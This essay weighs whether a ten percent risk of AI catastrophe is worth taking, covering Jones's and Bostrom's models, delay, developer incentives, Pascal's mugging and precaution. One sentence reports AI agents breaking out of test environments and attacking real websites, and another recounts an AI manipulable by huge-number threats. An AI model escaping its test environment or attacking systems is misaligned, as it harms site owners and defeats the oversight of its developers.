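If AI only makes people richer, a ten percent risk is too high with γ at 2 or 3, even in return for unlimited wealth. The risk is acceptable in the top row, but a γ of 1 or below also implies that people should take any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption, which Jones finds unappealing. Much economics research uses values above 1.

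The case for accepting the risk depends much more on medicine than on money, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does. AI that helps people live longer would also give them more of what they risk losing. The gain needed is fairly small. Putting other lifespans into Jones's equation shows that, with 10 percent growth, a ten percent risk breaks even once life expectancy rises from 100 to about 112 if γ is 2, or to about 120 if γ is 3.

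Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI only raises consumption, the acceptable risk falls toward zero as people discount the future less, because they are risking an endless future for a limited gain. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk in one of Jones's examples rises above 90 percent. Fewer deaths with the same birth rate mean a larger population, and the model counts every extra person as a benefit. The model also assumes that, without this AI, nobody will ever find another way to lengthen lives. A patient society would have little reason to believe that, so the 90 percent figure is not a good argument for rushing to build AI.

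Jones mentions two other reasons for caution. His model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. It may also be better to delay using AI until researchers have made it safer. Tom Houlden's 2024 extension of the model allows for such a pause. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

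### How much to spend on lowering the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build AI anyway and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. Jones starts with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's economic output to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American's share of a year's output.

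Jones's main example assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years. Few people think safety spending could remove the whole risk, so the example assumes it can remove at most half, and that spending a full year's output would achieve half of that reduction. Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8 percent of its output on safety every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the average was 8.1 percent, although the best amount was zero in a third of them. Neither result counts future generations.

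These percentages look too high by Jones's own valuation. Spending 15.8 percent of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. In return, each person's risk of death would fall by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 version of the model seems to count ten years of lost consumption as one. If we count all ten years, the best level of spending in the main example is zero.

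The correction matters less for anyone who accepts the ten percent figure. With a ten percent risk and the other assumptions unchanged, the best level of spending under the corrected equation is about 16 percent of output each year, or nearly $5 trillion in the United States. This result depends heavily on how effectively spending reduces the risk. Even with a ten percent risk, the best level of spending would again be zero if a whole year's output could remove only a tenth of the removable risk.

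### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Nick Bostrom makes the best-developed case against the ten percent argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He describes people who ask whether it would be wildly irresponsible to expose the whole species to "even a 1-in-10 chance of annihilation", and replies that going without superintelligence isn't safe either. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from aging and disease, and a superintelligent AI might prevent most of those deaths. The 800 million expected deaths from a ten percent risk are roughly the number of people who die every thirteen years at the current rate.

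The patient in his surgery comparison has advanced heart disease. Without an operation, the patient is unlikely to die on any given day but will probably die within months. Whether to operate depends on how long the patient would otherwise live and whether a better surgeon might soon be available.

In Bostrom's simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If it goes well, everyone keeps the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it then increases expected lifespan if

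(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 percent. On this measure, a ten percent risk of killing everybody would be worth taking for an AI that otherwise gave the average person another four and a half years, because 90 percent of 44.4 years is 40, the average number of years people have left without it.

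The 97 percent figure depends on valuing the thousandth year of life as highly as the next one. Discounting future years by 3 percent a year lowers the limit to about 44 percent. That is still far above ten percent, so people who find the longest lifespans implausible, or don't much care about them, need another objection.

A better objection is that the simple model offers only two choices, launching now or never launching. Bostrom agrees that timing matters, and most of his paper is about how long to wait.

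### Whether to wait for a safer launch

In Bostrom's timing model, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Waiting makes the launch of AI safer, but people whom AI could have saved die in the meantime. If the risk is 10 percent and research removes a tenth of it in the first year, waiting that year lowers the risk by one percentage point. But 2.5 percent of people in the model die each year, so waiting loses more lives than it saves.

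Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5 percent is too high. He assumes that someone with 40 years left has the same 1 in 40 chance of dying every year, but most people's chance of dying is low now and rises as they age. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or just under 0.8 percent of the world's population, which is the more relevant rate for a wait of a few years.

Bostrom's tables skip from a 5 percent risk to a 20 percent risk, but his formula also works for 10 percent. The table below compares the best delay at the death rate he uses with the best delay at the current death rate, assuming the current rate stays constant.

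| Share of the risk that safety work removes each year | Best delay at a 2.5% yearly death rate | Best delay at a 0.78% yearly death rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | None | 4.5 years |
| 20% | 5 weeks | 5.3 years |
| 50% | 19 months | 3.3 years |
| 90% | 12 months | 18 months |

At the current death rate, waiting is better in every row of the table. Launching immediately at a ten percent risk is best only if safety work removes less than about 6 percent of the risk each year. Nobody knows how fast safety work will reduce the risk, if at all, but anyone who expects even moderate progress should reject a launch today on Bostrom's own terms. The waits are short, though, whereas some campaigners want a permanent ban.

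The best delays are also short in Bostrom's more detailed models. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a highly capable system, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. In one scenario where such a system already exists, the best pause before releasing it is less than four months if the initial risk is 5 percent, and a little over a year if it is 20 percent. He summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then be prepared to pause before deploying it widely. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

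This advice depends on developers being able to stop at the right moment. Bostrom notes that the leading company is only a few months ahead, which limits how long it could pause before a rival caught up. If rivals would not agree to wait too, racing to that point could leave everyone with a dangerous system and no time to make it safe. In his model, a system is harmless until its launch, but a capable enough AI could cause harm while researchers are still testing it.

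Bostrom says that the sick and the poor, like the old, should generally prefer an earlier AI launch, and he argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would usually favor launching earlier. A grandmother may also want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, although Bostrom points out that they may want an earlier one to benefit her.

### Future generations and other replies to Bostrom

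Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive. He says this is not his considered view of what matters, and leaves future generations for later work. One reader commenting on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. If they had, humanity would probably have died out long ago.

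The reply is persuasive. Under the simple model, someone in the year 1000 should have performed a ritual that they believed had a 5 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95 percent chance of killing everyone. Hardly anyone today would approve of taking that chance.

Counting future people makes a large difference to the best delay. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) looks for the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of surviving. This kind of model leaves out ordinary deaths during the wait but includes other threats to humanity's survival. Suppose those threats have a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year, the AI risk is 10 percent today, and safety work cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year. The best delay is then about 22 years, by which time the AI risk is below 1 percent. With the same AI risk and rate of safety progress,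 the best choice under Bostrom's formula was to launch immediately, or to wait four and a half years with the lower death rate.

About 1.4 billion people would die during those 22 years at the current rate. Someone who cares only about people now alive could reasonably call such a wait a disaster, while someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival could think it worthwhile. Most people probably care about both, so they should want a delay somewhere between the ones those two would choose. They would reject launching AI at a ten percent risk of catastrophe unless they thought waiting was unlikely to make it much safer.

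Binder was nevertheless surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If other threats are serious and a well-behaved AI would protect people from them, never building it is also dangerous. Concern for future generations is therefore a reason to insist on a risk much lower than ten percent, but not a risk of zero.

Another reader objected that Bostrom's calculation leaves out much of what people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world they understand, and a world that does not end. The reader also complained that the surgery comparison puts a social planner in charge of the operation and ignores the patient's wishes. Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still want to know the tradeoffs. That is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but it means the result is only advice to the patient and can't replace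 the consent Häggström asked for.

Bostrom's model also averages risk across people. He says in a footnote that the risk can stand for the expected share of the population that dies when superintelligence is launched. His model, like Jones's, therefore treats the gamble as equivalent to the certain death of 800 million people. Many people who would consider the gamble would be horrified by a plan certain to kill 800 million people so that the others could live longer. Expected lifespan is the same in both cases, so it can't explain why they react differently.

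Bostrom's risk also covers only deaths, not a permanent loss of control. He notes that because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, the tolerable chance of building one could be even higher than 97 percent. Someone who thinks living forever under the control of an indifferent machine would be almost as bad as extinction should count that outcome as a loss too.

Häggström, the mathematician who gave the taxi example, is harsher. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls it "abhorrent" to argue for faster AI development in the present circumstances, and criticizes both Bostrom and Dario Amodei of Anthropic for doing so. He is 58, so if he were purely selfish, he should be more impatient than most people for a cure for aging. But like many older people, he does not decide such questions by his own life expectancy.

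### Why developers who see a high risk keep building

Amodei runs one of the companies most likely to build superintelligence, though he estimates a 25 percent chance that things go very badly. In SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise*, Jones sees the same tension in Sam Altman and others who develop and invest in AI. He says they admit that AI might be more important than electricity and more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

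Part of the explanation is that they expect enormous benefits. Jones cites Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* when he lists cures for cancer and an era of economic abundance among the possible gains. Under several of the assumptions in Jones's table, someone with those hopes could accept a 25 percent risk if AI also made people live much longer, but they would still need a reason to take that risk now rather than wait.

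Anthropic describes its work as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have companies that care about safety at the forefront than to leave that position to others. On this view, the company can change only the size of the risk, not whether humanity takes it. If the risk were 25 percent without a careful company in the race and 23 percent with one, an executive could believe both that the race is unacceptable and that joining it is right.

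The argument is valid, but it is hard for outsiders to check. A careful company also attracts money and talent to the field, and its products push rivals to move faster. If its presence raised the risk from 25 to 27 percent, then by the same reasoning it should leave. Executives have strong incentives to believe the more flattering estimate, and several companies can each believe that they are the careful one. A company that makes this argument is also committed to supporting rules that would slow all developers, since such rules would remove its reason for racing.

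Self-interest could also make executives more willing to take the risk. Binder worries that selfish people who want to survive have reason to accept riskier gambles than would be best for humanity, because they gain from a longer life and lose little if future generations never exist. Founders who expect success to bring them wealth and fame have even more to gain. This doesn't prove that any particular executive is acting selfishly, but it is a reason not to treat their willingness to continue as evidence that the gamble is good for everyone else.

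### When ten percent is too high

If the main benefit of AI is greater wealth, a ten percent risk is too high on most of the assumptions economists use. The exceptions are cases where extra consumption stays unusually valuable as people get richer, or where many people are so poor that it would transform their lives. Jones notes that people with low incomes would be more willing to accept such risks. Even then, the gains would have to reach them, and a poor country might get much of the same growth from existing technology.

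If AI would add several years to most people's lives, accepting a ten percent risk of catastrophe can be better than never building it. Refusing to build it would then be like refusing an operation because surgery is dangerous. But the risk is still too high if a few years of work would greatly reduce it and developers could be made to wait. It is also too high if safer, more specialized AI could deliver most of the medical benefits. Bostrom accepts a version of this last point, saying that effective anti-aging treatments from another source would justify a much longer delay.

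Accepting a ten percent risk is easiest to defend for someone who gives little weight to future generations, expects AI to cure aging soon, and thinks delay would add little safety. A dying patient might reasonably hold all three views. Someone who rejects any one of them has a good reason to refuse the risk now, though they might accept it once it falls to 1 or 2 percent.

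## The objection that the argument repeats Pascal's wager

All these calculations multiply the chance of a disaster by its size. Some critics distrust that method when the disaster is human extinction, because a large enough loss can make even a far-fetched danger look urgent. They compare warnings about AI to Pascal's wager, a seventeenth-century argument for believing in God.

### The wager and the mugging

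The mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people who doubt God's existence should still try to believe. If God exists, believers gain an eternity of happiness, and if not, they lose only some time and a few pleasures. Suppose someone gives God a one-in-a-million chance of existing and thinks belief costs one unit of happiness. The expected value of believing is then

(1/1,000,000 × ∞) − 1 = ∞

Because the reward in Pascal's wager is infinite, any probability above zero that God exists is enough to justify belief, even one in a trillion. Evidence about whether God exists therefore no longer matters.

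But other gods are possible. In a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky mentions a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. If that god has even a one-in-a-billion chance of existing, disbelief also has an infinite expected value, so comparing expected values gives no reason to choose belief over disbelief, or the reverse.

Yudkowsky's own puzzle has no infinities. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. In this notation, 3^3 is 27 and 3^^3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that gives higher probabilities to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Since a few symbols are enough to describe 3^^^^3, the AI could not give the threat a probability small enough to offset the number of deaths,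 so the threat would override everything else in its calculations.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) retells the puzzle as a conversation between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back more money the next day. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would keep the promise, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal still refuses, because he doubts that the mugger has that much money. So far, Pascal has been protected by the fact that bigger promises are less believable.

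The mugger gets around this by claiming that he can grant any amount of happiness by magic. Pascal puts the chance that he can and will do so at one in 10 quadrillion (10^16). The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days for it:

(10^18 ÷ 10^16) − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

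If the true chance were a thousand times smaller, Pascal should have kept his money, but nobody can tell two such tiny chances apart. The mugger could also have promised more to make up the difference. He gave no good reason to think that paying makes the reward more likely than refusing. One reader of Yudkowsky's post raised the same doubt about paying the five dollars. Yudkowsky had already seen that this reply is weaker here than against Pascal's wager. Enormous finite stakes cancel only if their probabilities match exactly, and even the slightest mismatch, multiplied by 3^^^^3, would still determine the choice. Another reader pointed out that anyone who gives in can be exploited again by "a few unfounded assertions involving big enough numbers".

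Scientists face a similar problem when someone suggests that a physics experiment might destroy the world. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) recommends three checks before anyone acts on a figure for expected deaths, and they are also good tests of the ten percent argument. We should be confident of a lower bound on the probability and an upper bound on the damage, and we should look for other hypotheses that give an equally high figure.

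### Who makes the comparison

In their essay AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor warn readers to "beware Pascal's wager". They say that anyone who treats extinction as unfathomably bad because it would prevent every future human life, physical or simulated, will conclude that extinction risks should always be everyone's top priority. But they also write that an estimate of ten percent over a few decades would be "high enough for the issue to be a top priority". They reject that estimate because they think nobody has justified it.

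A harsher critic, in *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, accuses people who campaign about AI risk of thinking like theologians, and suggests that a billion-dollar campaign for the original wager "might be more honest". The critic's evidence includes a remark by an atheist on the other side, who said his chance of changing his mind about God was definitely not as low as 10^-20. This is weak evidence, because someone can think 10^-20 is overconfident without wanting to reorganize their life around the possibility of being wrong.

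Other writers use Pascal's name more loosely. In September 2026 the news site Techdirt filed Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) under "Pascal's-AI-wager", although the article describes AI agents that had already broken out of test environments and attacked real websites. In *A Pascal’s Wager for AI Doomers*, the novelist Cory Doctorow, posting as mostlysignssomeportents (2026), calls worrying about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". If he is right, the danger isn't real, and there is no need to discuss how to treat small probabilities.

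### Why one in ten is an ordinary probability

The most direct reply is that ten percent isn't a tiny chance. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives the example of someone who knows her library gives away ice cream one day a week but can't remember which day. If she stops by to check, she isn't betting on a minuscule chance of an infinite reward. Her chance of getting ice cream is one in seven, not much better than one in ten. The essay puts the chance of extinction at only about 1 percent, but says that this is an ordinary probability too. About 1 percent of people in the United States, for example, are in prison or jail.

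Philosophers and scientists who warn about AI have replied that the probability of catastrophe is not tiny. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) calls the Pascal's mugging objection reasonable in general but irrelevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". Häggström also distinguishes his position from Pascal's in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He dislikes calling the risk "nonzero" because people tend to hear "very small", and his own estimate for the next hundred years was close to ten percent.

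Some philosophers would deal with the mugger by ignoring very small probabilities. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714, and philosophers call the rule Nicolausian discounting after him. Bradley Monton defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He also applies it to the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected value of the prize is infinite, so someone who maximizes expected value should pay any price to play, even though they will almost certainly win very little. Monton concludes that people who do this will probably end up needlessly poor.

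The rule requires a cutoff. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives 10^-20 as an example of a probability that people are tempted to disregard. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set a much higher cutoff of 1 in 10,000. A ten percent risk is a thousand times Buffon's cutoff, and even the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent is 38 times it. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million could use Buffon's rule to dismiss it, but they would already disagree with line 1 of the argument.

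A rule of ignoring small chances has its own problem. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) points out that in some lotteries every possible outcome has a small probability, and we shouldn't ignore any of them. If a million people each hold one ticket, we can't conclude that no one will win. Similarly, a critic could divide AI catastrophe into a billion detailed scenarios and dismiss each one as too unlikely. Anyone using the rule has to group the scenarios first, and the natural group here is every scenario in which AI kills everyone or takes control permanently.

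Another remedy is to cap how much any outcome can matter. If Pascal thought that nothing could be worth more than a million happy days, a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of the mugger's reward would be worth at most a ten-billionth of a day, and he would keep his wallet. A cap would make a ten percent chance of extinction acceptable only if the cap were so low that losing everyone counted as hardly worse than a much smaller disaster. So people can use either remedy to reject the mugger's reasoning and still refuse to board the plane.

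### From ten percent to "even one percent"

People who start with ten percent often end up defending a lower number. In an October 2025 interview with the Wall Street Journal, Yoshua Bengio said that catastrophes like extinction are so bad that they would be unacceptable "even if there was only a 1% chance" of one (quoted in Fortune, 2025, and Futurism's *Final Destination*). He used the same figure with podcast host Robert Wiblin when talking about "something going really, really bad".

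Bengio meant that he would object even if the risk were as low as 1 percent, not that he thought it was. A 1 percent chance of extinction would mean 80 million expected deaths, and people make real decisions about risks of this size. According to Price, NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman asked put it at about 1 in 100. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and lost two crews, so the engineers' 1 percent was a fairly good estimate of a real risk.

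However, Bengio's remark in the Wall Street Journal applies to both extinction and "less radical events", such as the destruction of democracies. Democracies have collapsed before and recovered, so a rule against any 1 percent chance of such a collapse needs a separate defense.

If someone calls a disaster "so bad that even 1 percent is unacceptable" solely because of its size, they can say the same of one in a million or one in a quadrillion, and will eventually be repeating the argument of Pascal's mugger. Someone who says "I think the risk is ten percent, and I would still refuse if I were wrong by a factor of ten" is instead checking whether her conclusion survives an error in the estimate. She still needs evidence that the risk is at least 1 percent.

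A good way to tell the argument from Pascal's wager is to ask what risk the speaker would accept. Someone who can name an acceptable risk is not judging by the size of the disaster alone. Price takes the rate of serious airline accidents, which he puts at roughly one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. Russell also gave numbers, and his limits were stricter. People may reasonably think both standards are too demanding.

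People interpret these percentages differently. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Lina Khan, when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. If 15 percent can sound reassuring, a speaker who drops from ten percent to one to show how serious the danger is may make it sound negligible instead.

### When one person's effect is tiny

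A reader who works in AI safety gave a better version of the objection in reply to *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. The reader wrote that even if the risk is large, a typical person can change it only by a vanishingly small amount. The total risk might be ten percent, while one particular action lowers it by one in a billion. This is a problem for line 5 of the argument, which calls on people to act.

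Gowers estimates that cutting the risk by 0.1 percent would save over eight million expected lives. That is correct if he means 0.1 percentage points, such as a cut from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. If he means one-thousandth of a ten percent risk, the cut is only 0.01 percentage points and saves about 800,000 expected lives. The table starts from the larger cut and assumes a population of eight billion.

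| Reduction in the probability of extinction | Expected lives saved | Equal contributions needed to lower the risk by one percentage point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 percentage points | 8 million | 10 |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| One in a billion | 8 | 10 million |
| One in a trillion | 0.008 | 10 billion |

Gowers was describing what mathematicians might achieve together. If a thousand of them contributed equally, each would lower the risk by one in a million. Their joint effort would have a noticeable effect, even though each share sounds like one of the mugger's numbers. An action that lowers the risk by one in a trillion is harder to defend in this way. Even if every person on Earth did the same, the risk would fall by less than one percentage point, and each person's contribution would save less than a hundredth of a life.

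Voting has the same structure. If one American has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and the better candidate's policies would be worth $1,000 more to each of the country's 340 million people, the expected benefit of voting is $340 billion ÷ 60 million, or about $5,700, for perhaps an hour's effort. A voter who applied Buffon's cutoff would ignore this chance, which is a reason to doubt that anyone should apply it to single contributions.

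In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) argues that it is hard to find a rule that counts against work on long-term risks without also counting against voting, wearing a seatbelt and building safer nuclear reactors. But he also calls it naive to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill used seatbelts and helmets to argue that acting on one-in-a-million odds isn't fanatical. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees about seatbelts but denies that such odds can justify arbitrarily large sacrifices. Fastening a seatbelt takes a second, and the small chances add up for the same person. If a seatbelt has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a driver's life on each trip, it has nearly a 5 percent chance of doing so over 50,000 trips. Someone who gives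 up a career for a one-in-a-million effect on AI risk sacrifices far more, and will almost certainly never know whether it made a difference.

Cost therefore matters as well as probability. The philosopher David Thorstad cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. A person who gave $10,000 a year to such a charity for 40 years would save about 80 lives. To save as many in expectation, a career in AI safety would have to lower the probability of extinction by one in 100 million. Many researchers could plausibly claim a reduction of that size if the field as a whole is making progress.

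They also need to be fairly sure that they are helping. Suppose a project has a 51 percent chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 49 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it lowers the risk by only one in 50 million, which saves 160 lives rather than 8,000. If the chances were reversed, it would cause 160 deaths on average. This is a more realistic version of the rival gods problem. Safety research can help companies build more powerful systems sooner, for instance, and a badly designed rule might favor the least careful developer.

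A small contribution to a large effort is reasonable when the whole effort could change the outcome, there is good evidence about whether it would help or harm, and the contributor gives up no more than the contribution's likely share of the benefit. The mugger's offer fails the second condition because his story lacks good evidence, and claiming more victims would not make it more believable.

This difficulty is much smaller when the audience is governments. Harari and colleagues appealed to world leaders, who can pass laws and sign treaties that might lower the risk by whole percentage points. Leaders also need evidence that a policy would work, but they don't have to rely on a tiny chance of making a difference.

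### Counting everyone who might ever live

These figures count only the eight billion people alive today. Benthall remarks that if future generations count too, the loss covers all human life until the sun burns out.

In a 2013 paper, Bostrom imagined one billion people living on Earth for another billion years. If each of them lives to 100, there will be 10^16 lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation, compared with 80 if only people alive now count. His largest figure is 10^52 lives. In a passage that Christian Tarsney quotes in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), Bostrom gives that figure a 1 percent chance of being right. He concludes that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.

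That is 10^20 lives, but multiplying his numbers gives 10^30. An error of a factor of ten billion would not change his conclusion. This is a reason to distrust it, because no realistic evidence about an action's effects could count against it either. Tarsney writes that even hardened utilitarians may find the conclusion troubling, and he looks for a way of making decisions that doesn't maximize expected value.

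*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents this kind of reasoning as another version of Pascal's mugging. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He claims no magic and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action could affect it. With 10^52 lives at stake, a one-in-10^50 chance that buying the pint helps humanity survive would be worth 100 lives in expectation, and so would the same chance that refusing helps.

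Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that these totals are far too high because they ignore later dangers. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting another billion years, the risk of extinction must stay below about two in a million per century. At ten percent per century, humanity can expect to survive only about nine more centuries.

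If the risk stays at ten percent per century, surviving this century secures it and, on average, nine more. At Bostrom's population of one billion, those ten centuries contain ten billion lives rather than 10^16. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would then save about ten million lives rather than ten trillion. Ten million is close to what Gowers got by counting only people alive today.

Thorstad also recalculates a published estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered a $250 billion program that would lower the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 percent of its current level. In one of their models, the program would save a year of life for between $18 and $50. When Thorstad added the other dangers humanity faces, at a total of 20 percent per century, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. When he also assumed that the program would lower the risk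 only in the present century, it rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

Finally, he objects that such estimates assume a large population, even though standard demographic models give a significant chance that it will fall well below a billion.

Pessimism makes the distant future less important to the argument. If another disaster is likely to follow soon, preventing an AI catastrophe doesn't gain much time. Someone who gives a high p(doom) and also appeals to trillions of future lives therefore has to explain why the danger will pass.

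Many people who worry about extinction think the risk is high now but will soon drop to a very low level for good, a view Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk fell to one in a million per century after this one, humanity could expect to last about a million centuries, which at one billion people per century comes to 10^15 lives. Giving that future even a 1 percent chance adds 10^13 expected lives, a thousand times the ten billion. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, starts from the larger total of 10^52 lives, so Thorstad's corrections matter even less.

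*Extinction risk and longtermism* also rejects his conclusion, but accepts that economists have reason to discount the future because people may not be around to enjoy it. It mentions the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of climate change, which used an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, or nearly ten percent per century. But a constant rate leaves out the possibility that the danger will pass, which matters most to Thorstad's critics and his opponents in the original debate.

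Thorstad is right that calculations with 10^16 or 10^52 lives rest on an assumption about safety in the distant future, though his critics are right that even a small credence in that assumption produces huge numbers. The ten percent argument doesn't depend on this dispute, because eight billion deaths are bad enough even for someone who doubts that unborn people should count. Future lives make the argument Pascalian only when someone uses them to justify actions with almost no chance of helping. A treaty that cut the risk by a full percentage point would be worth having whether or not future lives are counted. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Petra Kosonen argues that people who follow a rule of ignoring small chances should still give great weight to the far future.

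### When the number means "you cannot rule it out"

The objection is strongest when the estimate rests only on the possibility of disaster. The philosopher Michael LaBossiere comes close to arguing from that possibility alone in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2026). He compares an AI company to a neighbor who says that his home project might blow up the neighborhood. The neighbor may be lying, right or sincerely mistaken. LaBossiere argues that it makes sense to stop him if nobody knows that he is mistaken, and that nobody really knows whether the threat from AI is idle.

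Pascal also couldn't rule out that the mugger would keep his promise. Being unable to rule something out doesn't show whether its chance is one in ten or one in a quadrillion. If someone says "ten percent" to mean "who knows?", they are making a much weaker claim than an estimate of one in ten.

LaBossiere's neighbor differs from the mugger because he is visibly building something that other people can inspect, while the mugger offers nothing that anyone could check. Researchers can likewise study AI companies' current systems.

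The mugger is also hard to trust because he wants the wallet. LaBossiere suspects AI companies of a similar motive, since talk of doom can advertise how powerful their products are and persuade governments to write rules that keep out new competitors. That is a good reason to discount what executives say, but a weaker one for discounting employees who resign over the danger or academics with no company affiliation, who made up most of the respondents in the 2024 survey.

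Price also proposes that the worse a risk's consequences are, the heavier the burden of proof should be on people who dismiss it. By itself, this rule would help the mugger, who can make the consequences as bad as he likes. Price avoids the problem by considering who is giving the warning, and says that any practical response has to rely on their expertise. The engineers who warned NASA about the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had designed the part that failed. Price admits that the link between AI researchers and future systems is less direct, so their warnings deserve less trust than the engineers' did, but far more than the mugger's.

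The argument would also resemble Pascal's wager if many other fields produced similar warnings. If experts on malaria vaccines, batteries and electric airplanes all said that their work had a ten percent chance of killing everyone, we could not act on every warning and would have to doubt the method that produced them. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that most engineers would be baffled if asked whether their work might kill everyone, and that the exceptions work on nuclear bombs and biotechnology, which governments already regulate. Serious claims can also be made in favor of building AI, such as the hope that it would protect humanity from other disasters. These don't automatically cancel the risk, as one imaginary god cancels another, because people can estimate them separately and compare them.

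### Which versions escape

The objection does not apply when the speaker has positive reasons to think the risk is around ten percent, measures the stakes by the people now alive, and asks for something that could noticeably lower the risk. Nor does it apply at one percent, if that figure allows for error and the speaker can say what risk would be acceptable. An individual can use the argument to justify joining a large effort whose direction is reasonably clear, but not to justify every sacrifice.

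The objection holds when "ten percent" means only that nobody can rule out a catastrophe, or when a speaker keeps the same conclusion as the probability falls toward zero. It also holds when someone needs 10^52 future lives to make a one-in-a-trillion contribution look worthwhile. Critics who call the whole argument a Pascal's wager are usually wrong about the probability, but some of its defenders give them good reason to be suspicious.

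## The objection that precaution has no limit, and proposed risk thresholds

A one-in-ten chance is too large to dismiss as Pascalian, but critics also object that precaution has no limit. Many important technologies could go badly wrong, and so could efforts to prevent that. If a possible disaster is reason enough to stop AI, the same reasoning might justify stopping vaccines and power stations, or starting a war. Lawyers and philosophers have long debated this problem in connection with the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protection against serious harm before there is proof that the harm will occur.

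### Weak and strong precaution

At a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments declared that where damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty was not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls such rules weak versions of the principle and thinks no reasonable person could object to them. People buy smoke alarms without waiting for proof of a fire. The rule is still useful, because some industries demand proof of harm before they will accept regulation. Proof that asbestos was harmful came too late for many people who had already breathed it in.

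In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and endorsed a stronger version of the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity. A European conference on the seas went further, declaring that "even a small amount of doubt" about safety should stop an activity if the worst case is serious enough.

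Sunstein borrows a finer division from the legal scholar Richard Stewart, who distinguishes four versions of the precautionary principle. Applied to AI, the mildest would let governments regulate it without proof that it is dangerous. A more demanding version would keep AI well below the level of capability at which problems have appeared. Another would require developers to use the best available safeguards, and the strictest would ban AI unless developers showed that it posed no appreciable risk.

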